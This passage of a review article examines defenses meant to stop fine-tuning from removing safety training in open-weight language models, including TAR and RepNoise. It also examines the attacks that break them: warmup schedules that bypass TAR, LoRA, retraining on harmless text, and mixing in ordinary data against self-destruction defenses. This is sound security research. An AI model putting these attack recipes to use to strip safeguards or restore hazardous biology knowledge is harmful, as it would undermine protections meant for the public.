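In February 2026, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues published a much broader test in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, which compared RepNoise with nine other earlier methods and proposed a new one, SpecDef. Proposing a new defense gave Rosati some reason to want the older ones to fail, but he also had a reason to want RepNoise to succeed, since it was his own method.

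This time the attacker wanted biology knowledge. The team applied each method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer model from Meta, and fine-tuned the resulting models at five learning rates with three random seeds each. They counted the steps until the model scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio. They would also have stopped a run if the model's perplexity had doubled, meaning that it had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, but this didn't happen in any of the runs below. The table gives the average number of steps for RepNoise, TAR, an unlearning method called ELM and the undefended model, with the cost ratio in brackets.

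| Model | Starting score | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4% | 120 (1.3) | 33 (1.1) | 30 (1.5) | 23 (1.2) | 20 (2.0) |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | over 510 (over 5.4) | 40 (1.3) | 30 (1.5) | 30 (1.5) | 33 (3.3) |
| TAR | 29.0% | over 510 (over 5.4) | 126 (4.2) | 76 (3.8) | 66 (3.3) | 66 (6.6) |

The figure of 510 must be where the runs ended, not where the attack succeeded, because it appears for several methods at the lowest learning rate, always with a final score below 60%. RepNoise had reached 46.8% by then and TAR only 30.7%. Their true hitting times at this rate are unknown, so the ratio of 5.4 is a minimum.

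At the lowest learning rate, RepNoise makes an attacker do more than five times as much work, but at five times that rate the ratio falls to 1.3. Testing only at the lowest rate would therefore overstate the protection, since an attacker will naturally choose a rate that works quickly. The fastest attack on RepNoise took 30 steps, compared with 10 for the fastest attack on the undefended model, so the defense added about 20 steps. TAR did better, at 66 steps, but that is still very little training.

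The ratios are rough. The step counts suggest that the team checked the score only every ten steps, so the undefended model, recorded at 10 steps, may have passed 60% before then. The ratio of 3.3 for RepNoise at the highest rate could therefore be an underestimate. RepNoise's step count at that rate also varied widely between seeds (33 ± 15).

The models also started at different distances from the threshold, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The undefended model began less than 12 points below it, RepNoise over 27 and ELM almost 40. A model that starts further below may need more steps even if it learns just as fast, so part of each ratio could reflect the starting distance rather than resistance to training. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this problem and answer that all the earlier methods eventually reach the threshold wherever they start. That is a good reply to the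 claim that the defenses prevent an attack, but it doesn't establish how much they slow one down. Starting distance can't explain all the differences, though, because ELM started the furthest below and still reached 60% at least as quickly as RepNoise at every learning rate.

This table also doesn't directly test the 2024 claim, which was about harmful questions and a different model. A second experiment in the same paper comes much closer. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise weights released in 2024 on BeaverTails again, in batches of six examples. They counted an attack as successful once the classifier flagged more than 60% of the model's answers as harmful.

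| Learning rate | Steps to success | Examples used |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | none by step 2,597 | – |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 216 | about 1,300 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 143 | about 860 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 130 | 780 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 63 | about 380 |

In the last row, the defense's own lead author broke it within its stated limits. The attack used the original kind of data and one of the three original learning rates, and it needed fewer than 400 examples, whereas the 2024 tests had found resistance to 10,000. The rows above it count equally against the original tests, which had left out learning rates below 3 × 10⁻⁵ on the grounds that they didn't produce harmful models. The 2024 warning was about learning rates that were too high, but these attacks succeeded at rates as low as a sixth of the lowest one in the main tests.

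## TAR: a step limit that changed between versions of the paper

RepNoise's creators ran their main tests at three learning rates. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues tested Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a defense from the same year, against 28 attacks and set an explicit limit on the attacker's computing power. In the September 2024 version of their paper, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, they claimed that TAR withstands thousands of fine-tuning steps. Qi and colleagues then broke it with attacks of 1,000 steps, which is within that limit. By February 2025, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues had changed the claim to hundreds of steps, a limit that Qi's attacks exceed.

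### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues built TAR mainly to stop an attacker from restoring a model's knowledge of biological weapons, chemical weapons or hacking. They trained the defense into Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, in two stages.

The initial safeguard is a form of unlearning. Training assigns each token of hazardous text a fixed random vector and pushes the model's activations at that token toward the vector. An ordinary loss on harmless text keeps the model usable. On its own, this stage cut the WMDP-Bio score to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 61.6% on average.

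The second stage trains the model against attackers, much as Mądry and colleagues trained their digit classifier, except that these attackers change the weights. It has 750 rounds, and each one works like this:

1. The software takes the current weights and fine-tunes them for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At intervals along the way, it measures how much the attack has achieved, using hazardous text that the attack hasn't seen. This measurement is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attack is failing.
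3. It works out which change to the attacked weights would lower that loss, and makes the same change to the weights from before the attack.
4. In the same update, it adjusts the weights to preserve the model's general abilities.

The third step is an approximation. Calculating exactly how a change in the starting weights affects the outcome would mean tracing that change through all 64 steps of training, which takes too much computing. Tamirisa and colleagues instead treat the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so any change made before it carries over unchanged.

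The whole procedure minimizes this sum:

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack} \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}} \big[ L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta); D_{\text{TR}}) \big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}})$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack drawn from the training set of attacks, $D_{\text{TR}}$ is the unseen hazardous text and $D_{\text{retain}}$ is harmless text. The two λ values weight the two losses, at 4 to 1 for biology. The retain loss is the model's ordinary loss on harmless text, plus a penalty for moving its activations away from where the initial safeguard left them. The expectation means that TAR lowers the average loss over the simulated attacks, whereas Mądry and colleagues trained against the worst change they could find.

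Tamirisa and colleagues based the tamper-resistance loss on entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its predictions. Entropy is highest when the model gives all 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. Earlier researchers had used the negative of the attacker's loss, but Tamirisa's team found that a model trained this way learned to make the attacker's loss explode for the first few steps, after which the attack recovered. Training the model to have high entropy after the attack eventually defeated the simulated attackers for all 64 steps.

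In one test, the protection lasted much longer than 64 steps. The attacker's loss stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps, and a loss of 7 is about as bad as guessing evenly among 1,100 tokens. The same attack got past an older unlearning method in under 20 steps. Simulating longer attacks during training also made the protection last longer, so a defender can increase resistance by using more computing.

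For biology, the defenders simulated six attacks, combining three sources of text with two learning rates. All six changed all the weights and used the full learning rate from the first step. None used LoRA or a warmup, and the defense turned out to be weak against both.

### The reason for a limit

TAR's threat model gives the attacker unrestricted access to the weights but limited computing power, because someone with access to a large share of the computing power used for pretraining (the long initial training on general text) could train their own model without safeguards. This is a good reason to have some limit, since no safeguard matters to an attacker who doesn't need the model.

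But this argument supports only a very high limit. If each example has about 256 tokens, as in two of TAR's datasets, 500 steps with 64 examples each cover about 8 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion, nearly two million times as many. The argument supports a limit of 5,000 or 500,000 steps just as well as one of 500.

The 2024 text that Qi and colleagues examined claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. TAR's creators sometimes described the problem more broadly. In the October 2024 talk *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, one of them, Mazeika (2024), defined weight tampering as any attack that edits the weights, including fine-tuning.

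### Six attacks of 1,000 steps

Qi and colleagues tested the biology version of TAR. At the defenders' request, they mainly used its second release, TAR-Bio-v2. They took four attacks from the original paper and designed two more. All six ran for 1,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.00002.

| Attack | Training text | Weights trained | Learning-rate schedule | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
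| Original 1 | cell biology | all | constant | 32 |
| Original 2 | cell biology | all | constant | 64 |
| Original 3 | cell biology | all | 30-step warmup, then constant | 64 |
| Original 4 | cell biology | LoRA | constant | 64 |
| New 1 | cell biology | all | 100-step warmup, then decay | 64 |
| New 2 | the harmless "retain" text | all | 100-step warmup, then decay | 64 |

They began by repeating the first three attacks with the original code, five times each with different random seeds. The original paper had reported that attacks 1 and 3 failed completely and that attack 2 reached about 45% on WMDP-Bio. These scores fell within the range of the new runs. But for each of the three attacks, the most successful of the five runs scored above 60%, not far below the undefended model's score of roughly 70%.

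These were the defenders' own attacks, at a length they had chosen, so they broke the September claim within its stated limits. As with RepNoise, the first tests had missed this because of how the code ordered the examples. The code was supposed to shuffle them, but Qi's team found that a standard software library could replace the user's random seed with a default one. Tamirisa and colleagues later confirmed the problem and described a worse consequence. The test attacks had presented their examples only in orders that the simulated attacks had already used during training, so the tests partly repeated the defense's training.

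### Why a slow start defeats the defense

Even in the new runs, attacks 1 and 3 sometimes failed. To find out why, Qi and colleagues plotted the loss and the size of the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the weights. In the first few steps, the gradient was very large and the loss rose sharply. They suspected that these large early updates had badly damaged the model before the rest of the attack trained it.

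If so, an attacker should be able to avoid the damage by starting with a low learning rate. With a 100-step warmup, the first step uses only a hundredth of the full rate. Qi and colleagues tried this, along with a gradual decay afterwards, in the attack listed as New 1. The early spike largely disappeared, the loss fell smoothly toward zero, and the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. The test doesn't separate the effects of the warmup and the decay, but the timing of the spike suggests that the warmup accounts for most of the improvement.

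TAR uses an entropy loss to avoid a defense that works only in the attacker's first few steps. This succeeded in simulations, but against a real attack, much of the protection seems to have come from an explosion in those same early steps.

The defenders' results fit this explanation. When an attack failed to restore the hazardous knowledge, the model's general knowledge was low afterwards too. They argue that this is the attacker's problem, which is fair if the only aim is to stop attackers. But they also point out that an honest user could ruin the model by training it on data that contains some hazardous biology. Fine-tuning on economics texts did no such damage. It raised the score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% and left the WMDP-Bio score at 30.1%.

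Qi and colleagues estimate that New 1, which used the gentler schedule, took about 8.8 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, the same as Original 3. They ran the attacks on four Nvidia H100 processors. An attack of 1,000 steps covers roughly a twentieth as much text as the biology attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their own models.

The defenders could probably patch this weakness by simulating the gentler schedule during training. They had already done this for an attack that mixes hazardous and harmless text, which lowered the average score after such attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues see this as evidence that targeted patching works. The result also suggests that TAR protects much less well against attacks its creators haven't thought of, and they can't patch a model that people have already downloaded.

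### Recovery without the hazardous text

In the attack listed as New 2, Qi and colleagues trained only on text that TAR was supposed to leave alone. This also restored much of the WMDP-Bio score, though it took nearly three times as much computation because the examples were longer or the model had to process more tokens. They conclude, as they did for RepNoise, that the knowledge had remained in the model.

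The argument has a gap only for biology, because some useful biology may well have stayed in the harmless text. That text came from a slice of a public collection that the defenders had filtered for relevance to biology. Another language model then sorted the slice into cell biology, which became the hazardous set, and everything else, which became the harmless set.

Another of Qi's results is harder to dismiss. The biology safeguard had also lowered the model's scores on chemical and cybersecurity questions. Under some settings and seeds, fine-tuning on either set of texts restored those scores too. A model doesn't learn hacking from biology passages, so at least its cybersecurity knowledge must have survived in the weights.

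TAR's creators tested it against attacks that used harmless text, so they meant it to withstand this kind of attack. In that respect, the attack counts more clearly against TAR than the similar experiment did against RepNoise.

### Two checkpoints

The defenders released TAR-Bio-v1, the first version of the model, in August 2024. Qi and colleagues found that, without changing its weights, they could get it to answer biology questions better by asking them differently. In the standard test format it scored 24.0%, about the same as guessing. Adding the marker that normally opens a text for this model raised the score to 39.8%. When they put the question in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o identify the answer in its full reply, it scored above 45%.

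The weakness arose because the training text meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities mistakenly contained a good deal of the biology that the model was supposed to forget. On October 14, the defenders announced a retrained model, TAR-Bio-v2, in their code repository, *tamper-resistance* (2024), and asked people to use it for evaluations. The new model no longer had the weakness, and its score stayed between 24% and 28% in every format Qi's team tried.

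The second version was worse at ordinary biology, however. Qi and colleagues asked the models 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and used an older language model, GPT-2, to calculate the perplexity of the answers, a measure of how improbable the text is. It was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for v1 and 16.4 for v2. Many of v2's answers were strings of unrelated words and fragments of code.

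Both versions had also lost much of their general usefulness:

| Test | Undefended | TAR-Bio-v1 | TAR-Bio-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| Programming | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

The original paper used the general-knowledge exam to measure how much the biology safeguard reduced the model's abilities, and the loss of about ten points looks tolerable. But that exam only requires the model to rank four letters, while the mathematics and programming tests require it to write, and there it often produced nonsense. The last row shows that a model protected against one kind of misuse became more willing to help with others. Qi and colleagues suggest that the extra training may have weakened its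 original refusals.

A defense that damages a model this much can resist tampering more easily, since filling the weights with random numbers would resist it perfectly. Tamirisa and colleagues make this point themselves and say any evaluation has to count lost capabilities.

The difference between answering multiple-choice questions and writing text also limits what the attacks prove, because Qi and colleagues tested the recovered models only on multiple-choice questions. The falling training loss is weak evidence that these models could write again, because they saw the same 6,046 passages more than ten times over 1,000 steps.

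### An average over 28 attacks

TAR's creators had already reported that fine-tuning with LoRA largely broke the safeguard, and Qi and colleagues confirmed it with the attack listed as Original 4. But this weakness was hard to see in the original paper's main results table, which showed only the average score over all 28 attacks, only two of which used LoRA.

A made-up example with realistic numbers shows how well an average can hide such a failure. Suppose 26 attacks achieve nothing and leave the model at 28.1%, its score before any attack, while the two LoRA attacks restore the full 70.5% of the undefended model. The average is

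$$\frac{26 \times 28.1 + 2 \times 70.5}{28} \approx 31.1\%$$

This is only six points above guessing, but anyone who uses LoRA recovers all of the lost capability. LoRA is one of the tools attackers are most likely to pick, because it takes little compute.

The average also depends on which attacks the testers included. Of the 28 attacks, 20 trained on the same biology text with different settings. Adding ten more unsuccessful variants would have improved TAR's average without making the model any safer. Qi and colleagues accept that average performance can be worth knowing, but they say that testers who measure it should correct for such clusters, and that the worst case matters more for security. Under the definition of hitting time for a family of attacks, TAR's result would depend only on the two LoRA runs.

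The paper included the result for each attack, so the defenders didn't conceal the failures. But someone who read only the abstract and the main table would have thought much better of TAR than someone who looked up the LoRA runs.

Later work has reported results differently. *TamperBench* (2026), a collection of standard attacks, includes TAR among the models it tests. For each attack, it tries 40 combinations of settings and reports the most harmful result that lowers the model's score on a general exam by no more than 10%. This is much closer to what a patient attacker would do, though 40 trials also take more computing than one.

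### From thousands of steps to hundreds

Tamirisa and colleagues posted four versions of their paper, two in August 2024, one on September 14 and one on February 10, 2025. The last version appeared two months after Qi's results and makes narrower claims than the earlier ones.

| | September 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim in the abstract | thousands of steps | hundreds of steps |
| Length of attacks | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | 500 steps by default |
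| Number of attacks | 28 | 26 for biology, 24 for the other subjects |
| Attacks through prompts alone | not explicitly excluded | explicitly excluded |

An appendix to the February version explains most of the change. After correcting the shuffling error, the defenders repeated a 1,000-step attack five times and found, as Qi's team had, that the outcome depended on the order of the examples. But for the first 500 steps, the attacker's loss stayed on the same high plateau in all five runs. They write that this held for nearly all their attacks, and they based the new results on 500 steps. The appendix also describes the contaminated data and the prompt weakness it caused, but doesn't give that weakness as the reason for excluding attacks through prompts. It gives no reason for dropping two of the attacks.

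The new results, averaged over all attacks and three random seeds, were still much better than those of RMU, the unlearning method of Li and colleagues:

| Subject | Undefended | TAR before attack | TAR after attacks | RMU after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% |

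A second form of TAR, meant to preserve refusals instead of removing knowledge, did much worse. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts worked on it 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before the attacks, they worked more often on the TAR model (31.4%) than on the ordinary one (14.7%).

Narrowing the claim was the right response to the evidence, and the defenders were open about the errors behind it. They thank five members of Qi's team for discussions, and Qi's paper thanks three of TAR's creators. But they based the 500-step limit on where TAR stopped being reliable, rather than on how long an attacker could keep training. The limit is a useful description of TAR, but an attacker who knows it can train for another 500 steps.

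The main table in the February version also still averages results across 26 biology attacks, 20 of them on the same text, and the figure for each attack is itself an average of three runs. Since Qi's criticism was that an attacker needs only one lucky run, the best of the three runs would have been more informative than their mean.

### Did the attacks succeed before step 500?

The attacks by Qi and colleagues clearly refute the September claim. They also refute the February claim if they succeeded early enough, but Qi and colleagues measured accuracy only after the full 1,000 steps.

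The defenders' five repeated runs suggest that attacks starting at the full learning rate succeeded late. The plateau lasted about 500 steps in each run, which supports the new limit for such attacks.

With the gentler schedule, Qi's team saw the loss fall smoothly instead of spiking early, so the model may have recovered well before the end. But a falling loss doesn't show how the model would score on a test. The attack also can't just be stopped at step 500, because its schedule was designed for 1,000 steps and the learning rate was still almost 60% of its peak at that point. An attacker with only 500 steps would compress the warmup and decay to fit. The February list has no such attack, although it came out after Qi's paper. Its longest warmup is 30 steps. Testing the compressed schedule on TAR-Bio-v2 would take about half the computing of a run that Qi's team has already done.

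The 2026 sweep by Rosati and colleagues gives some indirect evidence, since TAR lasted only 66 to 126 steps at four of the five learning rates. Those four rates were within the range TAR's creators had tested, and the highest of the four, 0.00003, is between the two rates they trained against.

The sweep doesn't directly test the February claim, because Rosati's team used a newer base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their undefended model started at 48.2%, compared with 70.5% in TAR's own tests, a large enough gap that the scoring probably differed too. A difference in attack data could also matter, because TAR trained against particular collections of biology text. The sweep is good evidence that the method doesn't reliably provide 500 steps of protection on other models, but it doesn't show how many steps TAR-Bio-v2 withstands.

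The clearest evidence against TAR within the new limit comes from the defenders themselves. Even with 500 steps, they report "varying robustness" to LoRA and to some learning rates that the simulated attacks hadn't covered. Both are ordinary fine-tuning, which the threat model includes. The February abstract's claim that adversaries "cannot remove the safeguards even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning" is therefore stronger than the paper's own results support. A claim limited to full-weight fine-tuning at the learning rates used in training would have been much easier to defend.

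### Advice on claims

Qi and colleagues would probably have accepted such a claim. They ask that claims match a stated and well-tested threat model, not that defenses be perfect, and they count protection against accidental damage as progress. But if the attacker is allowed to use LoRA and it breaks the defense, they consider that a security failure, however well the defense does elsewhere.

Their checklist for testing follows from what went wrong with RepNoise and TAR:

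- Run each attack with several random seeds and report the worst outcome for the defender.
- Use widely tested training software, since a faulty attack makes a defense look strong.
- Search all the settings that the threat model allows, including the warmup, or narrow the threat model.
- Test a broad range of abilities and other safety behavior, not just one exam.
- Before claiming that a model has unlearned something, try other prompt formats and fine-tune it on unrelated text.

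They also recommend adaptive attacks. The 100-step warmup is a good example, because they designed it after seeing the gradient spike, and a blind search through settings might have taken much longer to find it.

The searching in that list takes a lot of compute. A defender who tries five learning rates, four warmups, three batch sizes and five seeds needs 300 runs for a single dataset, before considering LoRA. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that covering such a large space is often very difficult.

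They also concede that defenses like TAR may still make attacks require more resources in some cases. Later results support this. TAR slowed every successful attack in Rosati's sweep at least threefold. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that attacks without fine-tuning also weakened TAR, but TAR still resisted them better than the undefended model did.

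Some of the added difficulty depends on what the attacker knows, though. An attacker who fine-tunes TAR-Bio-v2 at a constant learning rate may fail several times and may give up, while one who has read Qi's paper can change two settings and expect to succeed on the first try.

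## Longer training: six defenses followed past their tested limits

TAR's protection was reliable for about 500 steps, and attackers could get past it by training for longer. Zloczower and colleagues tested whether other defenses have the same weakness. They attacked six of the fifteen methods in their survey with ordinary fine-tuning, training for much longer than usual.

Qi and colleagues had broken RepNoise and TAR by changing the random seed, the training software, the schedule or the data. A defender could answer that those failures came from faulty testing and that a well-built defense would hold. To test that answer, Zloczower and colleagues kept the attacker's data and objective fixed and didn't tailor the attack to any defense, so a cleverer method couldn't explain any loss of protection as training continued.

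### The defender commits first

A defender can also train for longer, but eventually has to stop and publish the weights. The attacker can then train for a given number of steps, check the result, and continue if the attack hasn't worked yet.

The defender also has to train for more steps than the attacker. TAR's training used 750 rounds of 64 simulated attack steps, or 48,000 steps in all, and attacks of 1,000 steps broke the result. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that a defender can't rely on training longer than the attacker, and that protection must withstand attacks with larger budgets than those used to build and test it.

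No experiment could show that a defense literally meets this standard, because every test ends at some point. A more practical standard is that outlasting the defense should take more computing than the attacker is willing to pay for. Checking this still requires tests long enough to measure how much computing it takes.

### Two strategies and four templates

A useful attack has to make the model harmful while keeping it capable. Twelve of the fifteen methods are designed mainly to stop the model from becoming harmful, an approach Zloczower and colleagues call anchoring. The other three are self-destruction defenses, which let the attacker train the model toward harmful answers but are designed to make its general abilities collapse in the process.

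The survey also sorts the methods into four templates by how their training represents the future attacker. Each template adds to an ordinary alignment loss, $L_{\text{align}}$, which trains the model to refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones.

Methods in the robust-basin template train the model to keep refusing when something disturbs it slightly. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, noticed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts a model's activations on the examples that originally taught it to refuse. More harmful data produced a larger shift, and they suspected that the shift was what broke the refusals. They therefore trained the model to refuse under the worst shift of limited size:

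$$\min_{w} \; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_{w,\epsilon}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a harmful prompt, $y_i$ is a safe answer, and $f_{w,\epsilon}$ is the model with weights $w$ after adding the shift $\epsilon$ to the activations in its layers. This is the same kind of problem that Mądry and colleagues solved for images, with ρ in place of the pixel limit. Each training step makes two passes through the model, one to find a damaging shift and one to update the weights with that shift in place. The assumed attacker moves the activations by no more than ρ. Because ρ is a distance, the defender can't tell from it how many steps an attacker would need to exceed it.

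The information-removal template covers RepNoise. Its general form is

$$L = L_{\text{align}} - \beta L_h + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}$$

where $L_h$ is the loss on harmful answers and $R_{\text{purge}}$ stands for a penalty such as RepNoise's noise term. Training scrambles the activations only in the model as released, so the defender is assuming an attacker who can't restore them.

In the look-ahead template, the defender simulates an attack during training and penalizes its success. TAR belongs here, with its 64 simulated steps. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate only one:

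$$\min_{w} \; f(w) + \lambda \left[ h(w) - h\!\left( w - \alpha \frac{\nabla h(w)}{\|\nabla h(w)\|} \right) \right]$$

The function $f$ is the alignment loss and $h$ is the loss on harmful answers. The bracket is how much $h$ falls when the simulated attacker takes a single step of length α. If $h$ falls from 3.0 to 2.6, the penalty is 0.4λ. For a small step, the bracket is roughly α times the size of the gradient of $h$, so the method makes $h$ less steep near the released weights.

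A defender can use the same template to make a model self-destruct. CTRAP simulates one harmful step and then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. This is intended to leave an attacker who takes such steps with a useless model.

Finally, a coupling trap ties harmful progress to lost ability without simulating an attack. SEAM does this by making the gradients for harmful text and ordinary tasks point in opposite directions, with a term that training pushes toward −1:

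$$L_{\text{couple}} = \cos\big(\nabla L_h, \nabla L_c\big)$$

$L_c$ is the loss on ordinary tasks, so a step that lowers the harmful loss should raise $L_c$. SDD's training data, which pairs harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant harmless answers, is meant to have the same effect. Both defenses are designed for an attacker who tries to lower only the harmful loss.

The templates' boundaries are somewhat loose. The survey's table lists AntiDote among the robust basins, while its text also describes the method as a look-ahead defense. The limits describe what a method trains against, which may not be where its protection ends. In one test, TAR's protection lasted more than fifteen times as long as the attacks it had simulated. The templates therefore give reason to suspect that protection will run out, but experiments are needed to find out when.

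### The experiment

Zloczower and colleagues tested Vaccine, VAA and SAM-unlearning from the robust-basin template, Booster and CTRAP from the look-ahead template, and SDD from the coupling traps. They tested no defense from the information-removal template. They built each defense into Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr, four open chat models with seven or eight billion weights.

The attack used LoRA on 9,000 harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails, with no ordinary text mixed in. Each step used eight examples, so one pass through the data (an epoch) took 9,000 / 8 = 1,125 steps, and three passes took 3,375. Testing six defenses on four models at three peak learning rates (10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴) took 72 runs. The undefended models received the same attack for comparison.

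They saved each model at 21 points, closely spaced at the start and further apart later. At each point, the model answered 1,000 harmful prompts that weren't in the attack data, and another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. The model being tested also answered 600 multiple-choice questions from four general tests, as a rough measure of its remaining abilities.

In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.372. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six defended models ended up about as harmful as the undefended one, within 0.013.

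VAA on Zephyr was the clearest exception, with low harmfulness at all 21 points. *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, the 2025 paper that introduced VAA, describes how to find the safety examples that a model forgets most easily. VAA's designers fine-tune an aligned model on harmless instructions mixed with 10% harmful examples, then count how often the model's answer to each original safety example flips from safe to harmful. According to Zloczower and colleagues, the defense then trains under small changes to the weights and gives more attention to whichever group of examples the model is handling worse. Nothing in this procedure explains why VAA worked so much better on Zephyr than on the other three models.

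In several other runs, harmfulness rose only as general ability fell. Under the survey's own definition, an attack that ruins the model has failed, so the 72 runs can't all count as successful attacks.

The attack took little compute. It showed the model 27,000 examples of at most 512 tokens each, or under 14 million tokens in total. That is less than a twentieth of the text in the biology attack by O'Brien and colleagues, which took 17 hours on two processors. The same processors could probably finish this attack in about an hour, although Zloczower and colleagues don't report the processor time.

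### Were the tests fair to the defenses?

Huang and colleagues designed Vaccine for fine-tuning services, whose customers may upload some harmful examples, and *Booster* has the same threat model. Neither sets a maximum number of training steps, but both assume that the company running the service does the training. Attackers who train the released weights themselves are therefore outside both threat models.

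The original claims were also modest. Huang and colleagues reported that Vaccine lowered their harmfulness score by up to 9.8% compared with ordinary alignment, and that Booster lowered it by up to 17.26% compared with Vaccine. The longer attack doesn't refute either figure, but it is good evidence against using these methods on their own to protect an open-weight model, which is the use the survey is about.

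The test of SAM-unlearning is more open to objection. Its designers built it to remove hazardous biology knowledge, but Zloczower and colleagues adapted it to preserve refusals on BeaverTails, which they acknowledge changes the task. A failure on the new task is weak evidence about how well the original resists relearning biology. Booster and CTRAP may also have been at a disadvantage, because the team chose settings for the other four defenses by testing for both harmfulness and ability, but used the last saved version of these two.

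Each run used a single random seed, although Qi and colleagues had shown how much seeds can matter. For most of the 72 runs this probably favors the defense, since a real attacker can repeat a failed attempt and keep the best result. The exception, VAA's success on Zephyr, is more doubtful. In an earlier version of their paper, Zloczower and colleagues ran a different attack with three seeds on Qwen3 protected by VAA, and the rate of harmful answers rose by 0.239 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.285. Because results can vary this much between seeds, the Zephyr result needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

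That earlier attack also bears on the runs that damaged the model. It trained on harmful and ordinary examples together:

$$L_{\text{attack}} = L_h + \lambda L_c$$

A self-destruction defense relies on the attacker ignoring the loss on ordinary tasks. If the attacker adds that loss to the objective, training steers away from changes that would wreck the model. Under this attack, SDD's rate of harmful answers rose by about 0.7 on all three models tested, while average scores on the general tests changed by less than two percentage points. With CTRAP, the rate rose by 0.23 to 0.38 and the general scores went up slightly. An attacker who ruins the model by training only on harmful data can therefore try adding some ordinary text, which is easy to find.

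The claim about all 72 runs is weaker than it sounds, because a model that went from 0.05 to 0.06 would satisfy it, and the undefended models became more harmful too. A defender cares about how much the defended and undefended models differ, and for how long. Suppose an undefended model reaches a harmfulness of 0.5 at step 70, a defended one does so at step 700, and both finish at 0.6. The defense made the attack take ten times as long to reach 0.5, but comparing only the final scores would show no effect.

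A tenfold delay may still help very little if the undefended attack takes one minute, since the defended one then takes ten. The same ratio would matter much more if the undefended attack took a month on a large cluster. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge the delays. They conclude that these defenses aren't yet durable protection, which is a narrower claim than saying they are useless.

Their own attack is also finite, so VAA might have failed on Zephyr at step 5,000 or held indefinitely. Changing an attack's settings can also strengthen it. *TamperBench* searched over attack settings for nine kinds of tampering and 21 models, and found that current defenses of this type largely fail. A thorough test would vary both the settings and the length, which quickly takes a lot of compute.

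### A new defense tested for 150 updates

Even so, short tests have continued. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a defense that tries to block the gradients an attacker would use. Its broad definition of success requires that no attack in a chosen class give the model the forbidden ability while keeping it useful. Attackers within the class can choose their own objective, optimizer and schedule.

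The method begins by fine-tuning a disposable copy of the model on a sample of forbidden text. Some internal units, called gates, become more active as the copy learns. The defenders discard the copy, return to the original weights and train the model to push the inputs of those gates far below zero. The gradient passing through a gate with input $u$ has the form

$$c \, \phi'(u) \, \mathbf{h}$$

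where $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation entering the gate, $c$ collects the effects of the rest of the network, and $\phi'$ is the slope of the gate's response. For very negative inputs the slope is close to zero. An attacker's updates through that gate should then be tiny, for as long as the input stays very negative.

To test this on hazardous biology, Li and colleagues defended Zephyr with 80 updates and attacked it with 150. Each attack update used 16 passages of 512 tokens at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the attack covered about 1.2 million tokens. The biology attack by O'Brien and colleagues covered roughly 250 times as many.

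After 125 of the 150 updates, the model with sealed gradients scored 34.1% on WMDP-Bio, compared with 65.4% for the undefended one. The other eight methods in the same test did nearly as well, scoring between 34.8% and 40.0%. RMU came second, although the 500-step attacks by Tamirisa and colleagues had largely undone it on a different model.

An attack this weak can't show whether a defense resists retraining or merely starts with a low score. It supports the paper's claim that gradient sealing did slightly better than the alternatives under the same conditions, though even that is uncertain with a single seed. It provides very little evidence about how the defense would hold up against the broad class of attackers in the definition. Li and colleagues state that they tested practical fine-tuning, not unlimited retraining, but fine-tuning for far more than 150 updates is practical.

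Their own measurements also suggest that the defense wears off. In another test, on a small Qwen model with questions about fictitious authors, the defense lowered the average slope of the selected gates from 0.400 to 0.308. Ten passes through the attack data, about 130 updates, raised it back to 0.374, undoing roughly 70% of the reduction.

### Reporting the whole curve

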